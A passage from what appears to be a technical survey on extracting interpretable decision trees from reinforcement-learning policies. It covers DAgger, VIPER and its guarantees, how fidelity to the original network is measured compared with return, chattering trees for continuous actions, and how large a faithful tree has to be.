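The error rate that matters is now the one in the states the copy itself visits. Call it ε again, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the later cost if the controller takes over immediately afterwards. Then

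J(copy) ≤ J(controller) + uTε.

With 200 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 1. But if one mistake can ruin the whole episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

### VIPER

DAgger treats all mistakes alike. A controller often comes with estimates of each action's expected return, but DAgger doesn't use them. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted trees small enough to verify automatically, and found that DAgger's trees were much larger than necessary.

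Let Q(s, a) be the return if the agent takes action a in state s and the controller chooses every action after that, and let V(s) be the return if the controller chooses this one as well. For a tree π, the loss in state s is

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

This is how much worse the result is when the tree makes one decision instead of the controller. It is zero if the two agree, close to zero if they disagree but the choice matters little, and negative if the tree's action is better.

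The gap in expected return between the controller and the tree is exactly T times the average loss over the states that the tree visits, where T is the number of steps in an episode. To see why, suppose the tree chooses the actions for the first t steps and the controller finishes the episode. Letting the tree choose one more action lowers the expected return by the average loss in the states reached after t steps. If the tree takes over one step at a time until it controls the whole episode, these losses add up to the full gap.

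CART cannot easily minimize this loss, because the loss depends on which wrong action the tree picks. Bastani and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound, which charges every disagreement as if the tree had picked the worst action. The charge in state s is the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taken over the actions a.

States with a high weight are the critical ones. If the controller always takes the action with the highest Q, this weight is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips.

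If the Mountain Car is at rest at position 0.45 under the velocity rule, pushing right gets it to the flag in 14 steps, so V is −14. Pushing left sends it back through the valley, and if this takes, say, 80 more steps, the weight is 80. In the middle of a fast swing, a single wrong push might add one step, for a weight of 1.

The full algorithm, VIPER, is DAgger with one extra step:

1. Let the controller drive in the first round and the newest tree in every later round. Record the states from M episodes.
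2. Label each state with the controller's action and add it to the collection.
3. Draw a new dataset from the collection, picking each state with probability proportional to w(s).
4. Fit a tree to the new dataset with CART.
5. After N rounds, test all N trees and return the best one.

Because of step 3, a leaf in a VIPER tree gives the action with the most total weight, which may not be the controller's most common action in those states. In the 100 states recorded from the invented network, the group with negative velocity had 48 left pushes and 2 right pushes, so a one-test tree gave it the action "push left". If the two right pushes each had a weight of 80 and the others a weight of 1, the resampled data would have about 160 right pushes for every 48 left ones, and the leaf would become "push right".

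For the invented network itself, the effect is mostly the opposite. Its odd pushes come when the car is barely moving and hardly affect the climb, so their weights are close to zero and a small VIPER tree will probably leave them out. The weight depends only on the controller's values, so it does not change from round to round. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, point out that states with a weight of zero in effect drop out of the data for good. In these states, by the controller's values, no action is worse than the controller's own. The controller still acts there, but the tree's action is whatever the neighbouring data happen to produce.

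In step 5, as Chen and colleagues describe it, VIPER runs the candidate trees in the environment and chooses the one that performs best, which may not be the one that copies the controller most closely.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for Q-DAgger, a version of DAgger that uses the weighted loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the N policies it produces satisfies

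J(tree) ≤ J(controller) + Tε + Õ(1).

J here is minus the expected return from the start of the episode, so lower is better. T is again the number of steps. ε is the lowest average loss that any single permitted policy achieves on all the states collected over the N rounds. The loss in a state is w(s) times a convex function that is at least 1 wherever the policy disagrees with the controller. Õ(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

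Unlike DAgger's bound, this one has no factor u, because ε now includes the reward lost through mistakes. A mistake that would lose a lot of reward therefore counts only if the policy makes it. DAgger's bound multiplies every error by the largest possible loss, even if all the errors are in harmless states. Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which the policy that agrees with the controller more often earns less reward.

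The bound is proved for Q-DAgger with convex losses, and it does not cover VIPER. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl as a function of the policy's adjustable numbers, so small adjustments lead to the best policy. The loss for a tree is not convex. Moving a threshold slightly has no effect until it passes a recorded state, and then that state's action may change. CART's greedy search is a further obstacle. Bastani and colleagues say that no learning algorithm for trees has the property the proof requires, and they call their use of CART a heuristic. Chen and colleagues later repeat DAgger's guarantee when describing VIPER, without stating this condition.

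The theorem also requires on the order of L²T² rounds, where L is the largest possible loss in a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1.6 billion rounds for a 200-step task in which one mistake can lose a return of 200. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds for Pong.

Even where the bound holds, it limits only the loss of return, and good performance is weak evidence that a tree explains the network.

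### Controllers without a value function

VIPER needs Q(s, a) for every action. A deep Q-network computes it, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a very common training algorithm, adjust the probabilities of the actions directly and do not produce a Q. For these controllers Bastani and colleagues substitute

Q(s, a) = log π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability that the controller takes action a in state s. The formula comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random as well as for doing the task. An optimal policy for that objective gives better actions exponentially higher probabilities, so the differences in log-probability correspond to differences in value.

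If we take V to be the value of the most probable action, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest probability to the lowest. The weight is 4.6 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.47 for probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. But an ordinary PPO network may not fit the theory. Its probabilities show how strongly it favours an action, and it may strongly favour one of several equally good actions.

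*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses another substitute for a PPO controller, the gap between the two highest action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. This gap equals the log-ratio of the probabilities of the two most likely actions. The two substitutes can give very different weights. Suppose two actions have a probability of 0.49 each and a third has 0.02. The first substitute gives a weight of 3.2 because one of the actions is unlikely, while the second gives zero because the top two are tied. The paper describes its version as an adaptation, so two trees both called VIPER may have learned from quite different selections of states.

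### Results since 2018

Bastani and colleagues' main comparison used the Atari game Pong. The trees received numbers such as the ball's position and velocity. The controller was a deep Q-network that read the screen's pixels, so the tests in these trees cannot simply be steps in the network's own computation. For each score, they looked for the smallest tree that reached it:

| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
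|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

At a perfect score, VIPER's tree is about a tenth of the size, which Bastani and colleagues think is probably because it is accurate in critical states. The table shows the size needed for a given score, so we can't tell from it which tree describes the network better.

In a version of cart-pole where the cart also has to move to the right, a tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) achieved the maximum return of 200. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, had 9,757 nodes. Its return of 4,014 was close to the network's 4,189, but the tree is too large for a person to read in full.

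Copying was also much easier than learning a tree from scratch. On cart-pole, an older method that trains a tree by trial and error reached a return of only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes.

VIPER has since become a standard baseline, with mixed results. In *DiPRL* (2026), the VIPER tree matches its PPO network on CartPole and does well on Mountain Car. On LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, the tree scores 164 and the network 283. On DoorKey, a grid puzzle with a key and a locked door, the tree scores 0.55 and the network 0.97.

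*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams of agents, where one tree's mistake changes the situation for the others. Its first method copies each agent separately while networks still control the other agents. Its second method grows all the trees together. While growing one tree, it discards a recorded situation if too few of the team's trees seem likely to choose the right action there, on the grounds that one correct action helps little when the others are wrong. This makes sense for trees that have to work together, but it is questionable for an explanation because it deliberately ignores situations where the trees copy the networks poorly. Milani and colleagues say they measure the trees' performance because they intend to deploy them.

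### Comparing the copying methods

In the largest comparison here, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made roughly 40,000 simpler copies of trained networks from a public collection. The copies were axis-aligned and oblique trees, linear policies and small networks. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as Mountain Car, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games with object positions as inputs.

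A single program implements all three methods. With one round it is plain copying, with several rounds it is DAgger, and with the weight w(s) switched on it is Q-DAgger. It returns the last policy, whereas VIPER returns the best one. Each copy learned from a total of 50,000 or 100,000 recorded steps. Kohler and colleagues scored the copies by their return, on a scale from a random agent's return to the original network's.

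DAgger beat plain copying on both the classic tasks and the robots. The copies almost always matched the networks on the classic tasks, but even the best method fell short of them on average on the robots and the Atari games. Q-DAgger beat DAgger on the Atari games.

The evidence for running the copy during training is fairly solid, at least if the goal is return, but the evidence for weighting is much weaker. Q-DAgger takes a minimum over a finite set of actions, so Kohler and colleagues could not use it on the robots, whose actions are continuous. On the classic tasks it copied only deep Q-networks, while the other methods also copied PPO networks, so the methods were not all tested on the same controllers. The Atari result comes from five repetitions of each method and does not include a comparison with plain copying.

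The averages also mix trees with the other kinds of copy, and the largest trees were set to 128 nodes, far fewer than the 769 that VIPER used for a perfect score in Pong. Repeating the comparison with agreement instead of return would be useful, since plain copying might do better on that measure.

### Where the training states come from

Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, held the amount of data fixed at 30,000 states and varied where the states came from:

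- *Episodes.* This is plain copying.
- *Box.* They ran the controller, noted the range of each feature, widened it by 1.5 times the interquartile range on both sides, and drew states uniformly from the resulting box. The controller supplied the action for each.
- *Iteration.* They started with 20,000 states from the controller's episodes. In each round they took 1,000 states visited by the best tree so far and added them with the controller's actions. This is close to DAgger, which uses the newest tree instead of the best.

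The experiments covered every tree depth from 1 to 10 on seven tasks, with ten repetitions. The table gives the smallest depth at which the trees solved each task, meaning that their average return reached a fixed threshold. An entry of 10+ means that none of the tested depths was enough.

| Task | Episodes, axis-aligned | Episodes, oblique | Box, oblique | Iteration, axis-aligned | Iteration, oblique |
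|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 1 | 1 | 10+ | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CartPole with a swing-up first | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 7 |
| LunarLander | 10+ | 10+ | 2 | 10+ | 2 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | 10+ | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Recorded episodes are poor training data for the tree when the task is to balance something. For example, a good controller swings a pendulum up quickly and then holds it upright, so most of the recorded states are nearly the same and only a few come from the swing-up. States the controller has learned to avoid do not appear at all.

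Only iteration combined with oblique tests solved everything, and neither reduces depth much alone. If we count 10+ as 10, the depths for axis-aligned trees from episodes add up to 38. Oblique tests lower the sum to 37, iteration lowers it to 35, and both together lower it to 18. Perhaps the shallow axis-aligned trees already represented as much as they could, so better data could not help them. On LunarLander, an oblique tree with three tests passes the threshold of 200, which VIPER's tree missed in *DiPRL*.

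Iteration is slower because every round needs new test episodes. A full run over all ten depths took about 850 seconds on Mountain Car, compared with 85 seconds for plain copying. Engelhardt and colleagues also trained ten oblique trees at each step and kept the one with the highest return, because the results depended heavily on the random starting point.

The Mountain Car tree is short enough to write out. Rearranged, its only test is to push right when

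velocity ≥ 0.0089 · position + 0.0042

and left otherwise. This is a slightly tilted version of the velocity rule, and it resembles the rule that SILVER found for a deep Q-network. It earned −107.5, while the plain velocity rule averaged −119.5 in Kundu's test.

Some of the trees had higher returns than the controllers they copied. In Mountain Car with continuous actions, the network's return was 93.5, compared with 94.2 for a tree of depth 1 and 93.7 for a tree of depth 2. As the trees got deeper, their returns fell towards the network's. Engelhardt and colleagues attribute this to deeper trees also copying the network's small mistakes. That is plausible, but it undermines their use of return to measure fidelity, because it implies that the most faithful trees don't have the highest returns.

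The box includes some combinations of features that are physically impossible, such as a sine and a cosine that don't belong to the same angle, and others that never occur in practice. In Mountain Car, for example, the deep Q-network pushes right when the car is far to the right of the valley and moving left at high speed, a situation its episodes never reach. Trees trained on the box learn this behavior and do worse at low depth. Engelhardt and colleagues call such actions "wrong". They are wrong for climbing the hill, but they match what the network would do. The one-test oblique tree pushes left in that region, unlike the network.

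## How closeness to the controller is measured

Engelhardt and colleagues judged their trees by return. Other researchers count how often the tree and the network choose the same action, and the two scores can rank the same trees in opposite orders. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley (2020) argues that researchers have to decide what a tree is for before they choose a score. A tree that will replace the network needs only a high return. If the network stays in charge and people read the tree to understand it, the tree should behave like the network. A tree that gets a higher return than the network is then a bad result, because it can hide the network's weaknesses.

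Bewley builds on a 2004 paper by Zhou about extracting rules from classifiers. When a classifier gets a case wrong, the extracted rules can either repeat the mistake, which makes them more like the classifier, or correct it, which makes them more accurate. In reinforcement learning there are usually no correct labels for individual actions, but matching the controller conflicts with earning a high return in much the same way.

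### Four measures

| Measure | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on the controller's visited states | Let the network drive and count the share of states in which the tree would choose the same action | How well does the tree predict what the agent normally does? |
| Fidelity on the tree's visited states | Let the tree drive and count the share of states in which the network would choose the same action | Does the tree act as the network would in the situations the tree gets into? |
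| Squared error | Average the squared difference between the two actions over either set of states | If actions are continuous, how far apart are they? |
| Ratio of returns | Divide the tree's average return by the network's | How well does the tree do the network's job? |

Fidelity and squared error measure how closely the tree's actions match the controller's. The ratio of returns compares only their total rewards, which can be equal even when the two policies act quite differently.

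For separate actions such as left and right, fidelity over n tested states is

F = (1/n) · Σ 1[tree(s) = controller(s)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the actions are the same and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't fix which states to test, and the answer depends on them. In the Mountain Car example, 4 of the 100 states recorded from the invented network lay in the two strips where it departs from the one-test tree, so the tree's fidelity on the network's visited states is 96%. On states drawn uniformly from the whole rectangle it is 97.6%. On states drawn only from the strips it is zero. Bewley suggests that people sometimes should choose the states on purpose, for example the critical ones, or those that bear on a particular question about the agent.

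A tree meant to explain the network should by default be compared with it on the states the network visits, even if DAgger or VIPER trained the tree mostly on states the tree reached.

### What 95% means

Suppose a tree has 95% fidelity on the network's visited states and an episode lasts 200 steps. The tree and the network then disagree 200 × 0.05 = 10 times per episode on average. If the disagreements were independent, the chance of an episode without any would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.0035%.

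| Fidelity | Disagreements per 200-step episode | Episodes without any, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.0035% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

If the environment has no randomness, the last column is also the chance that the tree would reproduce the network's whole episode from the same starting state. A tree with 95% fidelity is therefore good at predicting the next action but, on this assumption, very poor at predicting an entire run.

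Disagreements are rarely independent, though. The invented network and the one-test tree disagree at predictable moments, near the ends of a swing. A tree with 95% fidelity could disagree with the network ten times in every episode, or at every step of one episode in twenty and never in the rest. It would help if researchers also reported the share of episodes in which the two agree at every step.

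The tree also needs to be tested on states it was not trained on. A tree grown by CART without a depth limit can memorize its training states, and neighbouring states in an episode are nearly identical, so holding out whole episodes is safer than splitting one recording at random.

A tree that matches the controller very closely on new states may still perform less well when it takes control itself. Bewley describes trees that copied car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the policies in over 99.9% of unseen test states, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A competent driver rarely gets into the situations that lead to a crash, so testing a tree on the states that driver visits reveals little about how the tree handles those situations.

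**A high fidelity score can also be trivial.** If an agent takes the same action 90% of the time, a single-leaf tree that always predicts that action has a fidelity of 90%. Qian and colleagues trained an agent for Ms. Pac-Man with A2C, a policy-gradient method, and it chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. Their A2C agent for the game RoadRunner chose action 4 in all 278,159. Both agents' trees have one leaf and 100% fidelity. Qian and colleagues rightly say that these results don't show which kind of surrogate is better. The trees are still useful because they make it easy to see that neither agent reacted to anything in the recorded games.

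A simple correction is to compare the tree with the best one-leaf tree. If that tree has fidelity B, the share of its errors that the real tree removes is

(F − B) / (1 − B).

For the one-test Mountain Car tree, B is 50% because the network pushed left and right equally often, so the tree removes 92% of the errors. Where B is 90%, a tree with 95% fidelity removes only half of them. It is also useful to measure fidelity separately for each action. If a driver brakes in 5% of states, a tree that never brakes but otherwise matches the driver has 95% fidelity, even though it is wrong in every state where the driver brakes, and those are the states a safety inspector would ask about.

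Qian and colleagues print trees cut to a depth of three so that people can read them, but the fidelity and return they report are for the full trees. The printed trees could be much less faithful to the controller than the full ones.

Many networks output probabilities and draw an action at random, but researchers usually train the tree to give the most probable action. The tree may therefore be matched to a different agent from the one that runs. If the network chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a tree that always predicts the more probable one is right only 70% of the time. The two ways of choosing actions can also lead to very different results over whole episodes. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, networks with deliberately shortened training had to fetch a key and open a door in a small grid. They scored roughly 0.71 on average when they drew their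 actions at random and roughly 0.24 when they always took the most probable one. Even a tree that perfectly copied the most probable actions would be a poor guide to how such a network behaves when it draws them at random.

### A policy that agrees almost everywhere and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which fidelity and return lead to opposite conclusions. They define it for any length, and the numbers here are for one particular length.

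The states form a row, numbered from −99 to 99. The agent starts at 0 and has 300 steps. It can move left or right, and in state −98 it can also move down to collect a reward of 300. State 99, at the right end, gives a slightly smaller reward, say 299.5. There are no other rewards, state −99 is a dead end, and an impossible move ends the episode. The controller moves left to −98, then down, and collects the 300.

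Now take two trees with one leaf each. One always moves left and the other always moves right.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| States it visits | 0 to −99 | 0 to 99 |
| Fidelity on its own visited states | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Fidelity on the controller's route, from 0 to −98 | 98 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Return | 0 | 299.5 |
| Share of the controller's return | 0% | 99.8% |

The tree that always moves left makes one mistake, at −98, where it walks past the prize. The other tree agrees with the controller only in state 99, where right is the only move available, and it earns nearly everything. (Bastani and colleagues give the disagreement rates as 1/300 and 299/300, because they divide by the full 300 steps, although both policies finish after 100. Counting the visited states gives 1/100 and 99/100, and the argument is the same.)

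VIPER's loss instead measures how much return each of the tree's decisions loses. The tree that always moves left loses 300 through its single mistake, or 1 per step averaged over the 300 steps. The tree that always moves right loses nothing through its first 98 wrong moves, because the controller could still turn round and reach the prize in time. It loses 0.5 only when it moves into state 99, an average of 0.0017 per step. This loss therefore ranks the tree that always moves right above the other, as return does.

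Bastani and colleagues wanted a tree that performs well, so they were right to prefer a higher return. A tree meant to explain the agent should instead be chosen for how closely it matches the agent's actions. The description "the agent walks left" leaves out the turn at the end, which is a serious omission, but choosing the surrogate by its return would give "the agent walks right", which is false in every state on the agent's route.

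VIPER's weighting towards critical states would not cause this particular error. VIPER weights each state by how much the worst action there would lose, which is the full 300 in every state from −98 to 98, so all of these states count equally. But VIPER ends by keeping the candidate tree that performs best, and of these two it would keep the one that always moves right.

When the weights differ, they can make a leaf wrong about most of its states. In the earlier Mountain Car example, two right pushes with a weight of 80 each outweighed 48 left pushes, so the leaf was labeled "push right". That label has a plain fidelity of 4% and a weighted fidelity of 77%, while "push left" would have 96% and 23% (48/208). The reader would learn what the agent does in two unusual states and be misinformed about the other 48. A larger tree could represent both actions, so the conflict between the two measures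 is worst in the small trees that people can read.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that VIPER and similar methods optimise for reward without explicitly modelling how closely the copy matches the agent, so their explanations often fail to match it. In one scenario of the strategy game StarCraft II, they report a success rate of about 40% for VIPER's explanations. Their method subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the agent's and the copy's action probabilities. They report a closer match and better play in three StarCraft II scenarios.

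The complaint is partly fair. VIPER's loss does count disagreements, though it weights them unequally, and it is zero if the tree copies the network perfectly. The unequal weighting becomes a problem when the tree is too small to do that. Liu and colleagues' remedy also keeps return in the objective. Bewley would object to this compromise, since a tree meant only for reading doesn't need to play well.

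### Measured gaps between fidelity and return

An identity in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* makes it clear why the two scores come apart. For a controller that always takes its most probable action, with discount factor γ,

J(controller) − J(tree) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s) · A(s),

where J is the expected return and the sum runs over the states in which the two disagree. The term d(s) is the share of its time that the controller spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. A(s) is the return gained in s by taking the controller's action instead of the tree's, if the tree makes every later decision. Fidelity, with the same discounting, is 1 − Σ d(s) over the same states. It depends on how often the two disagree and leaves out A(s), the cost of each disagreement. This cost can also be negative, when the tree's action is the better one, so gains and losses may cancel.

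The same paper reports two cases in which copies had nearly equal fidelity but kept very different shares of the network's return. The copies are ordered lists of rules rather than trees, but the same measures apply. On CartPole, a list of nine rules agreed with the network in about 90% of held-out states and earned a return of about 210, or 43% of the network's 489.8. On DoorKey, lists with a median of nine rules agreed in 90.7% of states and earned 0.950, or 98% of the network's 0.966. Balancing a pole for hundreds of steps leaves little room for small errors, while a grid often has several equally short routes to the key.

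In the small key-and-door task, another program edited the copied rules and kept an edit only if it raised the return. For the networks with shortened training, the edits raised the rules' average return from about 0.60 to 0.81, the best possible in that task, but also raised their disagreement with the network from 29.2% to 31.5%. The edited rules therefore perform the task well but poorly describe the network, which earned 0.24.

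In October 2025, Qian and Zhao reported a surrogate for a PPO agent in the video game Ms. Pac-Man that had 82.9% fidelity but scored poorly. This surrogate was not a tree but a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action. In another game, RoadRunner, a decision tree had only 54.7% fidelity but outscored the deep Q-network it imitated. However, Qian and Zhao fitted these surrogates to very few states, 36 in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in RoadRunner, all picked because they seemed to lie between two actions.

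The newer results from Qian and colleagues, which come from surrogates fitted to every recorded state, are less dramatic. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's.

| Game and network | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, deep Q-network | about 100% | 87.1% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
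| RoadRunner, deep Q-network | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| LunarLander, deep Q-network | 45.6% | 198.4% |

In the later paper, the RoadRunner tree for the deep Q-network no longer scores higher than its network, and the logistic regression for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man keeps about three quarters of the agent's score. The tiny training sets probably explain much of the extreme results in the earlier paper. The agents also seem to differ, which complicates the comparison. The A2C agent for RoadRunner took several actions in the earlier paper and only one in the later.

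Fidelity and return also rank the surrogates differently in LunarLander. For the deep Q-network, the tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and earned less than half its return, while the logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned almost twice the network's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable for choosing a replacement for the network. As explanations, however, both surrogates mispredict the network's action in more than a fifth of states, and the logistic regression is slightly less accurate than the tree despite its higher return.

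These percentages can mislead, because a ratio depends on where the scale has its zero. LunarLander returns can be negative, so linear regression could score −1,471% of the deep Q-network's return there. In Mountain Car all returns are negative. The one-test tree's return of −119.5 is 115% of −103.7, the return of one of the networks it imitates, even though the tree is slower. Measured from −200, the score of a car that never reaches the goal, the tree's return is 84% of the network's. Kohler and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring from a random agent's return.

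A clear gap in return still means that the tree and the network differ in ways that affect return, because a tree that matched the network in every state it reached would earn the same return on average. But the two can also choose different actions and earn the same return, so equal returns don't show that the tree matches the network.

### Continuous actions and the chattering tree

Some agents choose a number, such as a force, instead of picking from a list. A tree gives one fixed number per leaf, while a network's output usually varies smoothly, so the two are almost never exactly equal and plain fidelity would be close to zero. Researchers use the mean squared error instead:

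MSE = (1/n) · Σ (tree(s) − controller(s))².

Papers often also report R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the controller's actions. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a one-leaf tree that always gives the average action.

Both measures are averages, so they can hide rare large errors. If forces range from −3 to 3, a tree that is off by 0.1 everywhere has an MSE of 0.01. A tree that matches the controller exactly except in one state in 3,600, where it applies a force of 3 instead of −3, has the same MSE.

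A small error on the controller's states also guarantees little about what happens if the tree takes over. An error of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches 13.8 after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such growth can be unavoidable, even in tasks where disturbances die out by themselves and the controller is smooth. In the tasks the paper constructs, if a smooth, deterministic copy learns only from recordings, its error in use can exceed its error on the controller's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This theorem doesn't cover trees, because their output jumps at every threshold. A second theorem, which does cover them, shows that when systems may be unstable, there are tasks on which every kind of copy that learns from recordings alone fails. The paper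 also shows that plain copying works if the recorded states are spread out widely enough and the controller keeps the system stable.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, which is unstable without control, and then trained a decision tree of depth 7 to copy the network. The network was trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. While recording data for the tree, they added random noise to the network's actions so that the data included near-falls and recoveries. They also gave the tree an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that a single test on this feature is equivalent to an oblique split on the two variables. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. The reward is 1 per step, so the tree's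 return equals the network's. Al-Tamari and Kadour also found a strong correlation between the tree's forces and the network's.

Even so, the network and the tree behave visibly differently. The network holds the pole nearly still with small, smooth forces. The tree switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right, which engineers call chatter, and the pole keeps swinging between two angles.

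A tree can produce chatter even when its MSE is low. Suppose that near the upright position the network's force varies evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and that the tree has two leaves there. Each leaf gives the average force in its half, −0.25 or 0.25. The MSE is 0.021, which seems tiny for forces of up to 3, and R² for these states is 0.75. But when the pole is almost upright, the network applies almost no force, while the tree pushes with 0.25 until the pole crosses the threshold, then pushes it back with the same force. More leaves make the jumps smaller but don't remove them.

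The tree balances the pole by striking it back and forth, which would wear out a motor, but the network does not. Someone who read the tree or watched it run might therefore misjudge how the network behaves. The difference does not show in the return and barely shows in the squared error, because neither takes the order of the actions into account. Al-Tamari and Kadour found it by letting each policy control the system on its own and plotting the force over time, and they counted changes of direction as a separate measure.

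## How large a faithful tree has to be

Adding leaves usually makes a tree match its controller more closely, but it also makes the tree harder to read. The number of leaves a faithful tree needs depends mainly on the shape of the boundaries between the controller's actions and on how many features those boundaries involve.

### A slanted boundary

Take a state with two features, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and a controller that pushes right when y is greater than x and left otherwise. The boundary is the diagonal of a unit square, which an axis-aligned tree can only approximate with a staircase. Suppose the tree cuts the square into n vertical strips of equal width and sets one threshold on y in each strip, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The tree then has 2n leaves. In each strip it is wrong in two small triangles with legs of length 1/(2n), so the total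 area of error is

n · 2 · ½ · (1/(2n))² = 1/(4n).

An error of 1% takes 25 strips and 50 leaves, and an error of 0.1% takes 500 leaves. A single oblique test, y − x > 0, makes no errors.

No other layout of the leaves does better than the strips. If the diagonal runs through a leaf over a width d, the leaf contains a square of side d with the diagonal through its corners, and whichever action the leaf gives is wrong in half of that square. The widths add up to 1, so k leaves must give the wrong action on at least 1/(2k) of the area, which is what the strips achieve. CART can need even more leaves because its search is greedy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) points out that programs that search for the best tree can learn from a controller's outputs as well as from ordinary labels. But the limit of 1/(2k) applies to those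 trees too.

A tree that is wrong on 1% of the area can also be wrong in a much larger share of the states the agent visits. All the small triangles lie within a vertical distance of 0.02 of the diagonal. If the agent spends its time spread evenly over that band, as it might when balancing something near a switching point, the 50-leaf tree is wrong in about a quarter of the states visited.

### More features

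The staircase extends to d features when the controller compares the last feature with the average of all the others. With two features, this is the same diagonal as before. The tree cuts each of the other features into n intervals and sets one threshold on the last feature in each of the resulting columns, so it has 2 · n^(d−1) leaves. The table gives the number of leaves needed for an error of at most 1% of the volume.

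| Features | Intervals per feature | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 17 | 578 |
| 4 | 14 | 5,488 |
| 5 | 12 | 41,472 |

Other layouts may save some of these leaves, but a single oblique test is exact in every row.

A feature affects the tree's size only if the boundary depends on it. A controller that uses only velocity needs one test, however many other features the state has. Agents also tend to visit a small part of the state space, so a tree that only has to be right there can be far smaller than the table suggests.

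### What oblique tests and formulas cost the reader

An oblique test replaces a staircase with one line, and the reader pays for it in arithmetic. One of the shortest models in the ORCAID study below, for a simulated swimmer with two motors, has a single test:

0.2 · (first joint angle) + 0.7 · (second joint angle) + 0.2 · (sideways speed) − 0.6 · (upward speed) + 0.2 · (turning speed of the first joint) > 0.4.

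Five weights are quicker to read than hundreds of thresholds, but picturing which postures of the swimmer satisfy this line still takes some work.

If the action is a number, such as a force, a leaf can hold a linear formula instead of a constant. Suppose the force equals a feature that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tree with k constant leaves has a mean squared error of at least 1/(12k²), so reaching an error of 0.0001 takes 29 leaves, while one leaf with the formula "force = feature" is exact. The formula also removes the jumps that made the pole-balancing tree chatter, at least within a leaf. But a leaf no longer gives one action. The force may even change sign within a leaf, so the reader has to evaluate the formula to learn which way the agent pushes.

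In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard studied an earlier design that also has formulas in its leaves. It grows one tree for each action. Each leaf has a linear formula that predicts the network's estimate of the return after that action, and the copy takes the action with the highest prediction. To find out what the copy does in one state of Mountain Car, a reader has to go down three trees, work out three formulas and compare the results. The copy gives the reader the network's estimates as well as its choices, but it is a laborious description of what the car does.

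Another remedy is to let branches rejoin after they split, which turns the tree into a decision diagram. Vidal and Ferry note that diagrams can compactly express patterns for which a tree needs exponentially many leaves. Suppose a controller pushes right when an odd number of its ten switches are on. A tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations, because changing any one switch changes the action. A diagram needs only 19 tests, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. The drawback is that several routes may lead to the same leaf, so a leaf no longer comes with one list of conditions.

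### ORCAID

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, combine oblique tests, formulas and merged regions in one method for controllers with continuous actions. It works as follows:

1. Run the network, record the states it visits, and rescale every continuous feature so that it runs from 0 to 1.
2. Group the states into clusters with k-means. Pick cluster centres at random, shift their continuous features slightly with random noise, and query the network for its action in each of the resulting states.
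3. Try many random oblique tests. For each one, fit a linear formula to the actions on either side, and score the test by the mean squared error of the formulas, weighted by the number of states on each side. If the best score is still too high, improve that test with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate weights.
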